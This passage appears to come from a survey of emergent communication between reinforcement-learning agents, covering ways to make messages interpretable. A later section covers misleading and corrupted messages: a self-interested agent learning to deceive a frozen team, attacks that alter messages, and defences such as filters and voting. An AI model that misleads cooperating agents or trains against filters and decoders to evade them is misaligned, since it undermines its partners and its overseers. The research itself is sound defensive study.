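The researchers tested these objectives in two tasks. In the first, each agent saw a handwritten digit, and the receiver had to name the sum of the two digits after getting one of 20 symbols from the sender. In the second, one agent could see where treasure was but not reach it, and the other could reach it but had to search several tunnels to find it. They trained 50 pairs for each condition. A run counted as a success if its final reward was higher than agents could achieve without communication. For the treasure task, this meant beating the best of 50 runs without communication.

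| Extra objective | Successful runs, digit sums | Successful runs, treasure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 28% |
| Listening | 88% | 64% |
| Signalling | 98% | 84% |
| Both | 100% | 94% |

An influence reward like the one Jaques and colleagues used produced no successful runs on digit sums and no significant gain in the treasure task. Eccles and colleagues suggest that a sender can maximise its influence over a given receiver even if its symbols don't depend on what it sees. High influence therefore does not prove that a message is informative, just as speaker consistency does not prove that receivers use it.

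Other systems have had more success with such objectives. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning via Communicative World Models* (2025) reports that agents trained without its causal-influence objective needed almost twice as many interactions to reach the same performance. *PIMAEX* (2025) extends the influence reward to encourage exploration, and *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) uses the mutual information between a message and the receiver's action. Once agents train on such a measure, a high score is weaker evidence of good communication. Lowe and colleagues recommend checking several measures for this reason. They also recommend comparing rewards between teams trained from scratch with and without a channel.

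Eccles and colleagues also tested whether the treasure code worked as it appeared to. In a typical successful run, one symbol meant the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel about 75% of the time. After 100 steps, the researchers replaced every message with that symbol. The receiver then reached the tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 without the replacement. In their best run, which had a more complicated code, the same kind of replacement cut the time from 85 steps to 41. The test shows that the receiver used the message, and it also supports an interpretation of the message because the researchers chose the symbol for its apparent meaning and predicted where the receiver would go.

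## Training messages that people can read

Eccles and colleagues could test what a treasure symbol meant because they could send it again. A CommNet vector almost never repeats exactly, so nobody can compile a dictionary by listing messages. During training, designers can make messages easier to interpret by restricting what a sender can transmit, or by adding a term to the loss that ties each message to something people already understand.

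### A small set of symbols

The simplest constraint replaces the vector with a symbol. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* does this while keeping attention similar to TarMAC's. The sender computes $b$ scores, and its message is a one-hot vector with a 1 at the highest score, so there are $b$ possible symbols. Another version sends a string of $b$ bits, which allows $2^b$ symbols. Each receiver sums the messages, weighted by attention. With one-hot messages, each entry in the sum corresponds to one symbol and equals the total attention the receiver gives to agents that sent it.

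Choosing the symbol with the highest score blocks backpropagation from the receiver to the sender. To compensate, the researchers also feed each agent's scores into its own choice of action. Training therefore seems to adjust the scores mainly to help the sender act, so a symbol can become tied to the sender's next move even if no receiver needs it.

The researchers compared discrete messages with continuous ones in three tasks. In the lever game, continuous messages did best, and the best discrete ones were 32-bit strings, which allow about 4.3 billion symbols. One-hot messages came fairly close with far fewer symbols but got worse beyond 128 symbols. In a version of predator-prey where predators could not see one another, 32-bit strings matched continuous messages, and every discrete code did much better than no communication. When three two-legged robots carried a package together, one-hot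 messages did about as well as continuous ones, but a vocabulary of 256 symbols did worse than no communication. A small vocabulary therefore reduced reward only slightly in these tasks, and the codes that came closest to continuous messages were sometimes too large for anyone to learn.

Discrete symbols can also improve performance. *Learning to Play Guess Who? and Inventing a Grounded Language* (2016) extended DIAL's one-bit messages to sets of orthogonal vectors, of which one-hot vectors are an example. It reports that this made the agents better at the guessing game and easier to interpret.

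Even when agents use a finite set of symbols, a person still has to work out what each one means. For predator-prey with 16 symbols, the researchers plotted the agents' observations with t-SNE and coloured each point by the symbol sent. Similar observations usually had the same colour. A person then chose one predator's messages by finding where each new observation fell on the plot and sending the most likely symbol. Over 20 episodes, the team's reward was slightly lower than with the predator's own messages and higher than with random ones. The person could do this without knowing what any symbol meant, so the test shows that people can imitate the sender, which is easier than understanding its messages.

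### Limits on information

An information bottleneck keeps the message as a vector but penalises the information it carries. The sender draws its message from a distribution $q(m \mid o)$ that depends on its observation, and the loss becomes

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(m \mid o)\,\Vert\, r(m)\big),$$

where $L_{\text{RL}}$ is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, $r$ is a fixed reference distribution, often a standard normal one, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Averaged over observations, the divergence is an upper bound on the mutual information between observation and message. Suppose the sender draws one entry of its message from a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1. The divergence for that entry is 3.8. If the entry doesn't help the receiver, training can cut the divergence to zero by turning the entry into standard noise.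 An interpreter then has fewer informative numbers to explain, although the remaining ones still have no labels.

Vector quantisation instead gives the channel a codebook of $K$ learned vectors. The sender's network computes a vector $z$, and the channel transmits the nearest codebook vector $e_k$. A standard training term is

$$\lVert \mathrm{sg}(z) - e_k\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert z - \mathrm{sg}(e_k)\rVert^2 ,$$

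where $\mathrm{sg}$ tells the training algorithm to treat a vector as a constant. The first part moves the codebook vector towards the sender's output, and the second keeps the output near the codebook. With 64 entries, a message carries at most 6 bits, and an observer can record it as a single index.

Recent results are mixed on how much reward agents lose when trained this way. Extra training terms, including a penalty on message entropy, helped CommNet in the 2025 study by Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, but the two robot arms of Chauhan and Bera (2026) seldom found a useful code with four symbols. *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization* (2026) combines both methods, but mainly to save bandwidth, which does not show what each codebook entry means.

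### Messages that reconstruct the observation

To give messages a known subject, Lin, Huh and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Ground Multi-Agent Communication with Autoencoders*, trained each sender to describe what it saw. An image network turns the agent's observation $o$ into 128 features, $\phi(o)$. An encoder compresses these into a discrete message $m$, and a decoder tries to recover the features from it. Training minimises

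$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lVert \phi(o) - \hat\phi(m)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $\hat\phi(m)$ is the decoder's reconstruction. Each agent learns separately, and no gradients pass between agents. The receiver learns from reward how to respond to the messages.

In the image game, two agents each saw a picture and had to name the category of the other agent's picture. In the doors task, the team earned a reward only if it opened the red door before the blue one. In the search task, three agents looked for the same goal. The table gives averages over ten training runs.

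| How agents learned to send | Image game, reward | Doors, reward | Search, steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No channel | 0.082 | 0.123 | 169.0 |
| From reward | 0.099 | 0.174 | 184.8 |
| From reward, with the objectives of Eccles and colleagues | 0.142 | 0.729 | 158.0 |
| By reconstruction | 0.348 | 0.984 | 103.5 |

Reconstruction therefore improved performance when agents had to learn separately. The comparison does not include methods such as CommNet, in which gradients pass between agents. When Lin and colleagues also trained a sending policy on reward, with the encoder's output as its input, performance fell in the first two tasks and stayed about the same in the third. They suggest the two kinds of training interfered with each other.

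The sender has no incentive to leave out facts the receiver doesn't need. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the method could fail when agents have to be selective about what they send. This fits the theoretical result that the best messages over a limited channel need not reconstruct the observation. If observations become more detailed but messages can't get longer, describing the surroundings could use up the bits needed to give the goal's position.

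The messages are also hard to read because the decoder reconstructs 128 network features, which people cannot interpret directly, and because agents may use different symbols for the same thing. To interpret the doors code, the researchers clustered 4,096 messages and looked at the scenes in which agents had sent them. One cluster matched scenes with no door in view, and another matched scenes after the red door had opened.

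### Messages tied to human words

Designers can also teach agents existing words. *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (2016) used a game in which a sender names an image and a receiver picks it out. The researchers alternated this game with ordinary image labelling, so that the sender also learned conventional names. The agents still communicated perfectly, and people could read many of the symbols as labels.

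Without such labels, a symbol may refer to something a person would not think of. *Learning to Communicate in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a variant in which the two agents see different images of the same concept, such as two dogs. Background colour and brightness no longer identify the right image, so the sender has more reason to name the animal. But purity, a measure of how well symbols match human categories, rose only slightly, to 45%.

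LangGround, which Huao Li and colleagues introduced in 2024, ties continuous messages to sentences. A language encoder $E$, trained in advance, turns a description $\ell$ of the sender's observation into a vector, and an extra loss pulls the message towards it:

$$L = L_{\text{RL}} + \lambda\, d\big(m, E(\ell)\big),$$

where $d$ measures distance and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pull. A person can then look for the sentence whose vector is closest to a message. But the message is still a vector, and the small differences between it and the sentence's vector may also carry information.

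Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed the vector from the channel. Their agents, called LAMARL, send words. A set of hand-written rules supplies example descriptions, such as the compass direction of a visible prey. The sender learns to produce each word $t_k$ of the description from its observation and the preceding words, by minimising

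$$L_{\text{capt}} = -\sum_{k} \log \hat p(t_k \mid o, t_0, \dots, t_{k-1}).$$

A second loss teaches agents to understand descriptions. It uses two encoders, $E^V$ for the team's observations $\mathbf{o}$ and $E^L$ for the matching text $\mathbf{l}$:

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = \sum_{j \neq k} \cos\big(E^V(\mathbf{o}_j), E^L(\mathbf{l}_k)\big) \;-\; \sum_{j} \cos\big(E^V(\mathbf{o}_j), E^L(\mathbf{l}_j)\big).$$

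Minimising it makes the vectors of matching observations and descriptions more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. The full loss is a weighted sum of these two terms and the usual policy and value losses.

LAMARL outperformed free vectors, autoencoded vectors and a version of LangGround in all five tasks, over seven runs each, although it learned slowly at first in one. Its messages averaged 1.19 words. The LangGround version was usually second, but in a task where two agents had to find landmarks of the same colour, it did no better than agents that could not communicate. The LangGround version's messages contained only four numbers, which may be too few to capture differences between sentences.

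Part of LAMARL's advantage comes from learning the language itself. Agents that learned it but had no communication channel still did better than agents with neither, so describing observations evidently helped them represent their surroundings. Agents that sent raw observations did worse than agents that sent words, even though raw observations contain more information.

The shared language also made it easier for agents that had not trained together to cooperate. When Toquebiau and colleagues mixed predators from separate training runs, LAMARL's success rate fell moderately but remained the highest. The LangGround version's success rate fell about as much as that of agents using free vectors, so pulling vectors towards the same sentences did not give separate teams a common code.

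The main drawback of this method is that designers must write rules that describe every observation. They must also know in advance what is worth saying. If a task depended on which way a prey was running, agents with words only for its position could not report that directly.

### Free vectors and word weights in 3D navigation

*Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* compares unstructured and structured messages in a task called CoMON. A navigator moves through a simulated building with a first-person camera and must visit coloured cylinders in a set order. An oracle has a map that shows the cylinders and the navigator, but only the navigator knows which colour comes next. The two exchange messages twice before each move.

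In the free version, a message is two real numbers. In the structured version, the sender gives two "words" weights $p_1$ and $p_2$ that add up to 1, and the receiver computes $p_1 w_1 + p_2 w_2$, where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are its own learned vectors for those words. The researchers first tried to make agents send a single word at a time, but training failed.

| Navigator's help | Goals found, 1 goal | 2 goals | 3 goals | 3 goals, adjusted for path length |
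|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 39% | 26% | 16% |
| Free vectors | 87% | 77% | 63% | 39% |
| Word weights | 85% | 80% | 70% | 50% |
| Its own copy of the map | 89% | 80% | 70% | 52% |

The structured messages did not clearly hurt performance with one goal and improved it with three. On sequences of five goals, longer than any in training, navigators found 52% of the goals with word weights and 26% with free vectors. The word weights did better even though they contain only one independent number, since the two weights must add up to 1.

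The researchers could partly interpret both codes. A linear probe on the navigator's first free message identified which of eight colours the goal was 69.7% of the time. A probe on the oracle's second free message identified which of four ranges of angle the goal's direction fell in 58% of the time. The researchers sorted the values of $p_1$ in the structured messages into low, middle and high. In the oracle's second message, low values mostly meant that the goal was behind the navigator and out of view, middle values that it was close in front, and high values that it was further ahead. A classifier predicted the category from the goal's position with about 89% accuracy.

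These percentages do not show that the structured code is easier to read, because the researchers predicted the fact from the message for free vectors, but the message from the fact for word weights. Predicting the message can be easy even when it reveals little. For example, the navigator's first message had one category for red, white and black goals and another for the other five colours. Colour predicts the category almost perfectly, but someone who sees only the category still has three or five colours to choose from.

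### Translating messages after training

Constraints are of no use for a system that someone has already trained. *Translating Neuralese* (2017) leaves the agents alone and matches their vectors to phrases that people use in the same game. Human players and agents may follow different strategies, so a phrase and a vector that often occur in the same situation need not mean the same thing. The method instead asks what a listener could infer from each. If the listener observes $o_b$ and receives message $m$, its belief about the sender's observation $o_a$ is

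$$\beta(m, o_b) = p(o_a \mid m, o_b) \propto p(m \mid o_a)\,p(o_a, o_b).$$

The best translation of $m$ is the phrase $w$ that minimises the average of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\beta(m,o_b)\,\Vert\,\beta(w,o_b))$ over situations where the sender would use $m$. The researchers estimate this average from samples.

A translation that preserves the sender's meaning may not lead the listener to the right action. Suppose one language has a name for every shape, and another has only "few" and "many" for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever according to the shape's size. "Many" is the accurate translation of "hexagon", but in the researchers' example only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. The researchers chose accuracy because they wanted people to form true beliefs about the agents. They also proved, for a simplified game, that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the average divergence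 is at most $D$, a listener that makes the best use of its beliefs loses at most $\sqrt{2D}$ in expected reward.

To test the translations, the researchers had a simulated human listener use a translated message to choose which of two situations the sender had been in. The simulated listener's choices matched those of real people 77 to 83% of the time. The table compares the method's translations with random phrases and with phrases chosen because they often occur in the same situations as the message.

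| Task | Random phrase | Co-occurring phrase | Belief matching | Messages written by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming colours | 50% | 72% | 86% | 83% |
| Describing birds | 50% | 57% | 75% | 77% |
| Driving | 50% | 45% | 57% | 77% |

Translation worked well when the message described one object, but it scored only 7 points above chance in the driving task, where two cars that could not see each other had to reach their goals without colliding. The cars' messages may have encoded distinctions that the human players had no phrase for. Of the three tasks, driving is the most like the traffic junction, so success with colours is weak evidence that the method could decode CommNet's messages.

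### Small tests of learned vocabularies

Two recent methods look for structure in sequences of symbols. In *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers*, Bhardwaj (2025) trained a speaker and a listener that have separate Transformers and pass no gradients to each other. In this method, called Differentiable Inter-Agent Transformers (DIAT), the speaker adds one character per turn, and the listener sees only the characters sent so far.

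The tasks were tiny. With four possible observations and two characters, the agents found a word for each observation. With ten observations and three characters, they failed on one observation. With a larger set, they found consistent words for only a small part of the set. In a disaster game on a 3×3 grid, the speaker had 27 possible strings but used them to distinguish only two regions. The listener rescued a survivor in 65% of episodes, compared with 34% for a baseline. Adding one obstacle cut the listener's rate to 39%, compared with 32% for the baseline.

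The clearest vocabulary came from six shapes in two colours. Strings for red shapes used only the letters b, d and e, and strings for blue shapes used only a, c and f. Among the red shapes, "b" was a vertical line, "bb" a horizontal line, "e" a diagonal cross and "be" an upright cross. Bhardwaj suggests that the two lines share a letter because they look alike, and that "be" combines the words for a vertical line and a diagonal cross.

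The rules of the game allow a simpler explanation, in which "be" need not be a compound word. The listener guessed after every character, and the episode ended when it guessed correctly, so "be" could occur only after the listener had heard "b" and guessed wrong. The first letter may have narrowed the options to a few shapes, and the second may have indicated which of them was correct.

*Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (Vanderplaetse, Siebert and Dupont, 2026) presents an algorithm that automates the search for such patterns. The algorithm groups messages by a property of the image, such as its first shape, and finds positions where every message in the group has the same symbol. It then discards positions that never change in any group. The result is a list of rules that link symbols to properties.

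The algorithm was applied to a game in which a listener picks the image a speaker has described. One set of images had only 100 combinations of two shapes and their relative position. With one type of image processing, seven of the ten symbols in each message never changed, and the algorithm found six rules for the other three. For example, one symbol appeared whenever both shapes were empty circles. No rule identified the relative position of the shapes. The rules described a code that often failed, since listeners picked the right image only 24 to 36% of the time, depending on how the network processed images.

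Accuracy was about 95% with photographs of nine kinds of people, animals and round objects, but the rules were much less helpful. Vanderplaetse and colleagues found that one speaker used whole strings for single attributes, such as skateboarding, so its rules amounted to a list of messages to memorise. The algorithm also does not analyse the listener, which may ignore a symbol that appears in a rule.

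### When the receiver relies on something else

With every method in this section, a message can have an obvious meaning while the receiver responds to something an observer has not recorded. For example, in the discrete agents with attention, each receiver's policy also takes its attention weights as input. These weights are real numbers that depend on what the other agents see. With four predators, each one gets four such numbers alongside the symbols, and a transcript of the symbols would omit them.

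Consistent with this concern, performance fell much more for discrete messages than for continuous ones when the researchers replaced the learned weights with equal ones. They suggest that continuous messages, unlike symbols, can make up for the missing weights. But the drop would also occur if the weights had carried information that the symbols lacked. Giving receivers the weights from another episode, with the symbols unchanged, would help distinguish these explanations.

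CoMON's word weights raise a similar problem. The oracle learns the colour of the next goal only from the navigator's first message. If an episode has three goals of different, randomly chosen colours, the message's category leaves at least two of those colours possible about 73% of the time. Yet the team found as many goals as a navigator with its own map, by routes almost as short. The oracle may therefore be using small differences in $p_1$ that disappear when researchers sort the values into categories. Researchers could test this by rounding $p_1$ before it reaches the oracle.

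Designers can remove the other channels through which agents pass information. A DIAT listener receives only the string, so any information it has about the image must come from the characters and the fact that the game is still going. LAMARL agents receive words from their partners, but no vectors. A transcript therefore contains everything the agents send each other, though a receiver may still ignore the words or interpret them in an unexpected way.

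The other reply is to change what the receiver gets. In CoMON, sending random messages whenever the navigator could see the goal did not affect performance. The researchers then added a false goal to the building but not to the oracle's map, and the share of goals found fell to 29%. They conclude that the navigator relies on its camera once it can see a goal. The oracle kept sending the same kinds of messages at those moments, so the message "close in front" was accurate and readable but had no effect.

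Toquebiau and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether agents respond to words according to their human meanings. They put trained predators in an empty grid and inserted messages that reported a prey to the north, south, east or west. The predators generally became more likely to move in the direction named, though the effect was less clear for "west" because they already tended to go that way. Since the grid was empty, the messages must have caused the moves.

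The test covers single words in a simple setting, and it doesn't show whether agents also convey something extra through their choice or order of words. Toquebiau and colleagues also trained agents whose messages came straight from the hand-written rules, and these agents did about as well as LAMARL, so the plain descriptions were enough for that level of performance. But those agents had learned with the rule-based messages from the start. Replacing a trained LAMARL team's messages with rule-based ones would be a stricter test, because a drop in reward would mean that the receivers had relied on something the descriptions leave out.

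## Misleading and corrupted messages

A decoder trained only on cooperative agents is reliable only while they keep cooperating, and whether they do depends on their rewards. In the typical simulations that Lazaridou and Baroni survey, agents share one reward, so their incentives are perfectly aligned. A sender that misinforms a receiver then usually lowers its own reward. A false report could help only by compensating for another error, for example by exaggerating a danger so that a car that tends to brake too late brakes in time.

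When interests conflict, a sender may do better by staying silent, as competing predators do, or by misleading its receivers. In 1982 the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed "cheap talk", meaning messages that are free to send and that nobody can verify. Suppose a sender knows a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The receiver wants its action to equal that number, but the sender wants the action to be 0.1 higher. If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would always exaggerate. But the receiver can trust a coarser message, in which the sender reports only whether the number is above or below 0.3. The receiver then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, 0.65 or 0.15. A sender whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both. Senders with higher numbers prefer 0.65 and those with lower numbers prefer 0.15,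 so none of them gains by lying. If the sender wants the action to be at least 0.25 higher, the receiver can't trust even a coarse message and does best to ignore it.

This result assumes that the receiver knows the sender's interests and has adjusted to them. A network that has stopped learning cannot adjust, so a sender can gain much more by misleading it.

### A self-interested agent in a cooperative team

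Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with an agent that learned only from its own reward. The other agents' parameters stayed fixed. Agents could communicate directly within a certain distance, and neighbours relayed information further. The team combined its messages as

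$$\mathbf{X}' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbf{S}^k\, \mathbf{X}\, \mathbf{H}_k ,$$

where each row of $\mathbf{X}$ is one agent's encoded observation, $\mathbf{S}$ records which agents are in range of each other, and $\mathbf{S}^k$ carries information over $k$ links. The matrices $\mathbf{H}_k$ are learned. The cooperative agents share theirs, while the self-interested agent has its own matrices and its own encoder.

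The self-interested agent, $n$, learns by following the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j(a^j \mid z)\; A^n\Big].$$

Here $\theta^n$ are its parameters, $\pi^j(a^j \mid z)$ is the probability of agent $j$'s action given all the agents' observations $z$, and $A^n$ is how much better agent $n$ did than expected. The sum includes the other agents' actions because those actions depend on agent $n$'s messages. Training therefore changes the messages to make the others more likely to act in ways that benefit agent $n$. CommNet's senders also learn from gradients that pass through their receivers, but they are trained to increase the team's reward.

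The researchers used three tasks. In the coverage task, six agents explored a 24×24 grid with obstacles, and an agent earned a point for entering a cell that no agent had visited. In split coverage, a wall with a one-cell gap divided the grid, and only cells on the far side earned points. In path planning, 16 agents in a 12×12 warehouse each earned a point for every step spent at their own goal, and no two agents could occupy the same cell. The table gives the average return per agent.

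| Task | Agent | All cooperative, no channel | All cooperative, with channel | Self-interested agent cannot send | Self-interested agent can send | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cooperative | 63.2 | 67.1 | 58.6 | 45.6 | 60.8 |
| Coverage | Self-interested | – | – | 45.5 | 103.7 | 32.9 |
| Split coverage | Cooperative | 38.9 | 52.9 | 47.5 | 34.8 | 50.8 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested | – | – | 27.6 | 90.9 | 10.4 |
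| Path planning | Cooperative | 22.4 | 29.1 | 28.0 | 8.9 | 27.1 |
| Path planning | Self-interested | – | – | 17.8 | 37.7 | 5.6 |

The ability to send messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128%, 229% and 112% in the three tasks. In each task, the cooperative agents then did worse than a fully cooperative team with no communication channel.

In the coverage tasks, the self-interested agent gained about as much as the others lost. It gained 58 points in the first task, while the five cooperative agents together lost 65, and in split coverage both figures were about 63. Each cell normally earns a point only once, so a cell that one agent leaves alone is available to another. In path planning, the self-interested agent gained 20 points and the other 15 together lost about 287. Agents can block one another in that task, so misleading messages can lower the team's score by far more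 than they raise the sender's.

Blumenkamp and Prorok stress that the self-interested agent merely disregards the other agents' rewards and was not programmed to harm them, and that manipulation emerges when agents compete for a limited resource. To test this, they placed the self-interested agent alone in one half of a divided grid and the cooperative team in the other, with the communication links intact. The ability to send messages then made no difference to either side's return.

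The team also recovered once the researchers let it continue training alongside the self-interested agent. That agent's returns ended up lower than when it could not send messages, although they varied widely in path planning. This is closer to the situation Crawford and Sobel analysed, because the receivers could now respond to the sender's behaviour. But the two sides trained in turn, and Blumenkamp and Prorok left simultaneous training to future work. A self-interested agent that kept learning might have found new ways to mislead the team.

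### What the decoder can establish

To interpret the messages, the researchers trained a decoder that reconstructs a map of what the sender observed from its message, whereas a typical probe predicts a single fact. They trained it on 50,000 samples of cooperative agents' observations and messages. They kept only about one time step in ten, which made the samples less alike.

The decoder was much more accurate for cooperative agents than for the self-interested one. In example episodes of the coverage tasks, the maps decoded from cooperative agents' messages matched the cells they had visited, but the self-interested agent's maps did not. In path planning, the goal decoded from its messages was in the wrong place.

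These results establish that the self-interested agent no longer encodes its observations as the team does. Concluding that it reports false information also requires assuming that it still uses the team's code. Its encoder can produce any vector that influences the receivers to the agent's benefit, including vectors that no cooperative agent would send. The decoder produces a map from any input, so the map it produces from such a vector might be meaningless.

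The assumption is reasonable to some extent, because the receivers had learned only the team's code and could not change. A message that makes them act as though an area has already been covered works as a false report, however the sender's network produced it. A second decoder supports this interpretation. The researchers trained it to take the vector each agent held after combining messages and reconstruct that agent's estimate of what the whole team had covered. The reconstructed estimates became wrong when the self-interested agent could communicate. But this decoder, too, may be unreliable on unfamiliar vectors.

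Researchers could get stronger evidence by replacing the message with a cooperative agent's message that decodes to the same false map. If the receivers reacted in the same way, the decoded content would probably explain the original message's effect. As a control, researchers could decode messages from the divided grid, where an agent gains nothing by misleading the others. If the agent's decoded maps were false there too, its encoder might simply have drifted away from the team's code.

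### Measured damage to CommNet, TarMAC and NDQ

A sender may also be faulty, or an attacker may control it. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, studied attacks on teams that had finished training. They picked one agent at random and trained it to lower the team's reward by altering its messages. The agent kept choosing its actions as before, which made the attack harder to notice.

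Altered messages cut CommNet's team return in a version of predator-prey with three predators and six moving prey. The return fell by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they did. TarMAC's success rate in the traffic junction fell from 99.9% to 87.2% on the easy grid. On the hard grid it fell from 94.9% to 88.8%, but with an uncertainty of 7.3 points, so that drop could be due to chance. NDQ, a system designed for limited bandwidth, also won far fewer StarCraft battles when its messages were altered.

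The tasks and team sizes differed, so CommNet's larger losses do not show that averaging is more fragile than attention. With three predators, the altered message made up half of the average that each of the other two received. In the traffic junction, a car could receive messages from up to 4 others on the easy grid and 19 on the hard one.

Random errors sometimes do little harm. CommNet's return did not clearly fall at the start of training, when the attacker was in effect adding random noise. Pina and colleagues instead compressed messages so that the receiver could recover them only approximately. Performance fell as compression increased, but the agents still learned the tasks. They had trained with the compression in place, so they could adapt to it.

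Replacing messages completely with random ones can do much more damage than adding small errors, which leave most of the original information intact. A random replacement can also look like a valid message about a different situation. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-agent Communication Based on Decentralization-Oriented Adversarial Training*, tested complete replacement on T2MAC, a system whose agents learn whom to communicate with. In the traffic junction, its success rate fell from 91.7% to 43.6% with random messages and to 45.8% with messages trained to do harm.

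*Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) points out that a lost message only withholds information, while a manipulated one becomes part of the receiver's history and distorts how the receiver interprets later messages. If agents exchange messages twice before acting, honest agents may pass on the false information. An observer who finds an error in an agent's message therefore cannot assume that the error began with that agent.

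### One bad message in an average and in a weighted sum

In a CommNet team of $J$ agents, each sender's share of the average is fixed at $1/(J-1)$. If every entry of a message lies between −1 and 1, one bad sender can move an entry of the average by at most $2/(J-1)$, or 0.22 in a team of ten. The effects of several bad senders can add up. Without a limit on the entries, even one sender can move the average by any amount. *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an agent that moves according to the average of the coordinates it receives. A single extreme coordinate can distort that average.

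In TarMAC, a sender's share depends partly on its own signature. Suppose a receiver gives a score of 0 to every message except the bad one, which scores $s$. With $N$ messages in total, including the receiver's own, the weight on the bad one is

$$\alpha = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s} + N - 1}.$$

| Score of the bad message | Weight among 10 messages | Weight among 100 messages |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
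| 2 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.36 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

A bad sender with a high enough score can almost completely determine the combined message. If message entries lie between −1 and 1, it can shift an entry by nearly 2, whatever the size of the team. A larger team gives much less protection than it does with averaging, because the score needed for a given weight grows only with the logarithm of the team's size.

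In the earlier example with agents A and B, the receiver's query was $(2,0)$ and its combined message was about 7.2. If B changes its signature from $(0,2)$ to $(4,0)$ and keeps its value of −10, its weight rises from 0.05 to 0.93 and the combined message becomes −8.8. A filter that checked only the values would miss this change. If the receiver used a plain average instead, the signature would have no effect.

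Attention gives better protection when a fault corrupts a value but leaves the signature intact. B's original signature gave it a weight of 0.05, so an error of 10 in its value would move the combined message by about 0.5. If the three values were averaged instead, the same error would move it by 3.3. With attention, however, an error of 10 in A's value would move the message by 7.7. A bad sender also broadcasts the same signature to every receiver, so it cannot score highly with two receivers whose queries point in opposite directions.

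Designers can cap the weight one sender gets by limiting the lengths of signatures and queries. If every score lies between −1 and 1, none of ten messages can get more than 0.45 of the total weight. But the same limit would stop a receiver from concentrating on an honest sender with an urgent warning.

### Detecting and repairing bad messages

Xue and colleagues defended their teams of agents with a two-stage filter. A detector estimates whether each message is malicious, and a second network replaces suspect messages with a reconstruction of what the sender would normally have sent. Both networks learn from examples in which the researchers know which messages were altered and what the originals were.

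The filter brought CommNet's return close to its original level and raised TarMAC's success rate on the easy grid from 87.2% to 96.4%. It also worked when two of NDQ's four agents were malicious, although training it took longer. But when the attacker trained against a fixed filter, CommNet's return fell again, by about 30% without the penalty for failed catches and 20% with it.

They then trained a series of attackers and filters, each new one learning to beat a mixture of those on the other side. The mixture of filters achieved higher expected returns than a single filter in all six tests, but the improvements were only about 2 to 11%. Such a filter also complicates interpretation, because the receiver acts on the reconstructed message, so a record of what agents sent would not show what their receivers used.

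*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) describes a filter that needs no examples of attacks. Nearby agents should observe related things, so a receiver can check whether its neighbours' messages are consistent given their positions. The receiver uses this check to compute its confidence in each sender, then multiplies the sender's contribution by that confidence. This resembles attention, except that the weight depends on agreement with other messages instead of on a signature that the sender supplies.

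The test used six agents that each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide whether the picture showed an aeroplane or a car. One agent could be faulty or trained to mislead the others. The attackers had varying knowledge of the other agents' defences. A "naive" attacker is trained without knowledge of the filter, a "cautious" one keeps its messages within the normal range, and an "omniscient" one trains against the filter itself. The table gives the cooperative agents' accuracy.

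| Filter | No bad sender | Faulty | Naive | Cautious | Omniscient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 74.2% | 50.2% | 54.9% | – |
| Reject very long vectors | 72.0% | 71.4% | 72.3% | 56.3% | – |
| Check agreement | 76.2% | 74.6% | 75.2% | 73.5% | 63.5% |

Rejecting unusually long vectors stopped the naive attacker but not the cautious one. The agreement check stopped both but was less effective against an attacker that knew how the check worked. The filter also has to allow for enough bad senders. With two cautious attackers among eight agents, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two and 57.8% when it allowed for only one.

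Mitchell and colleagues also applied the filter to the coverage task that Blumenkamp and Prorok had used. After 58 steps, the time six ideal agents would need to finish, a team with a naive self-interested agent had covered 64% as much as a fully cooperative team. With the filter, it covered 92% as much, or 80% if the self-interested agent had trained against the filter.

A simpler defence is to take the median of the messages, entry by entry, which one extreme message can barely change. But it reduced an honest team's coverage to 71% of its usual level, only slightly better than without communication. The researchers explain that the median also filters out most cooperative messages. They also seem to have added it to a team trained with sums, so part of the loss may have occurred because the receivers weren't trained on medians.

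### Guarantees from voting

Sun and colleagues apply the vote or median to actions instead of messages. In their method, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME), an agent learns to act on a random subset of $k$ messages. When deployed, it computes an action for every possible subset of $k$ messages and chooses the most common one, or the median if actions are continuous.

Suppose an agent receives nine messages, of which two may be bad, and $k = 2$. There are 36 pairs of messages, and 21 of them contain no bad message. If an action gets more than 15 votes, at least one of those clean pairs must have voted for it, whatever the bad messages contain. In general, with $N$ agents and $C$ bad messages, the winning action needs more than

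$$\binom{N-1}{k} - \binom{N-1-C}{k}$$

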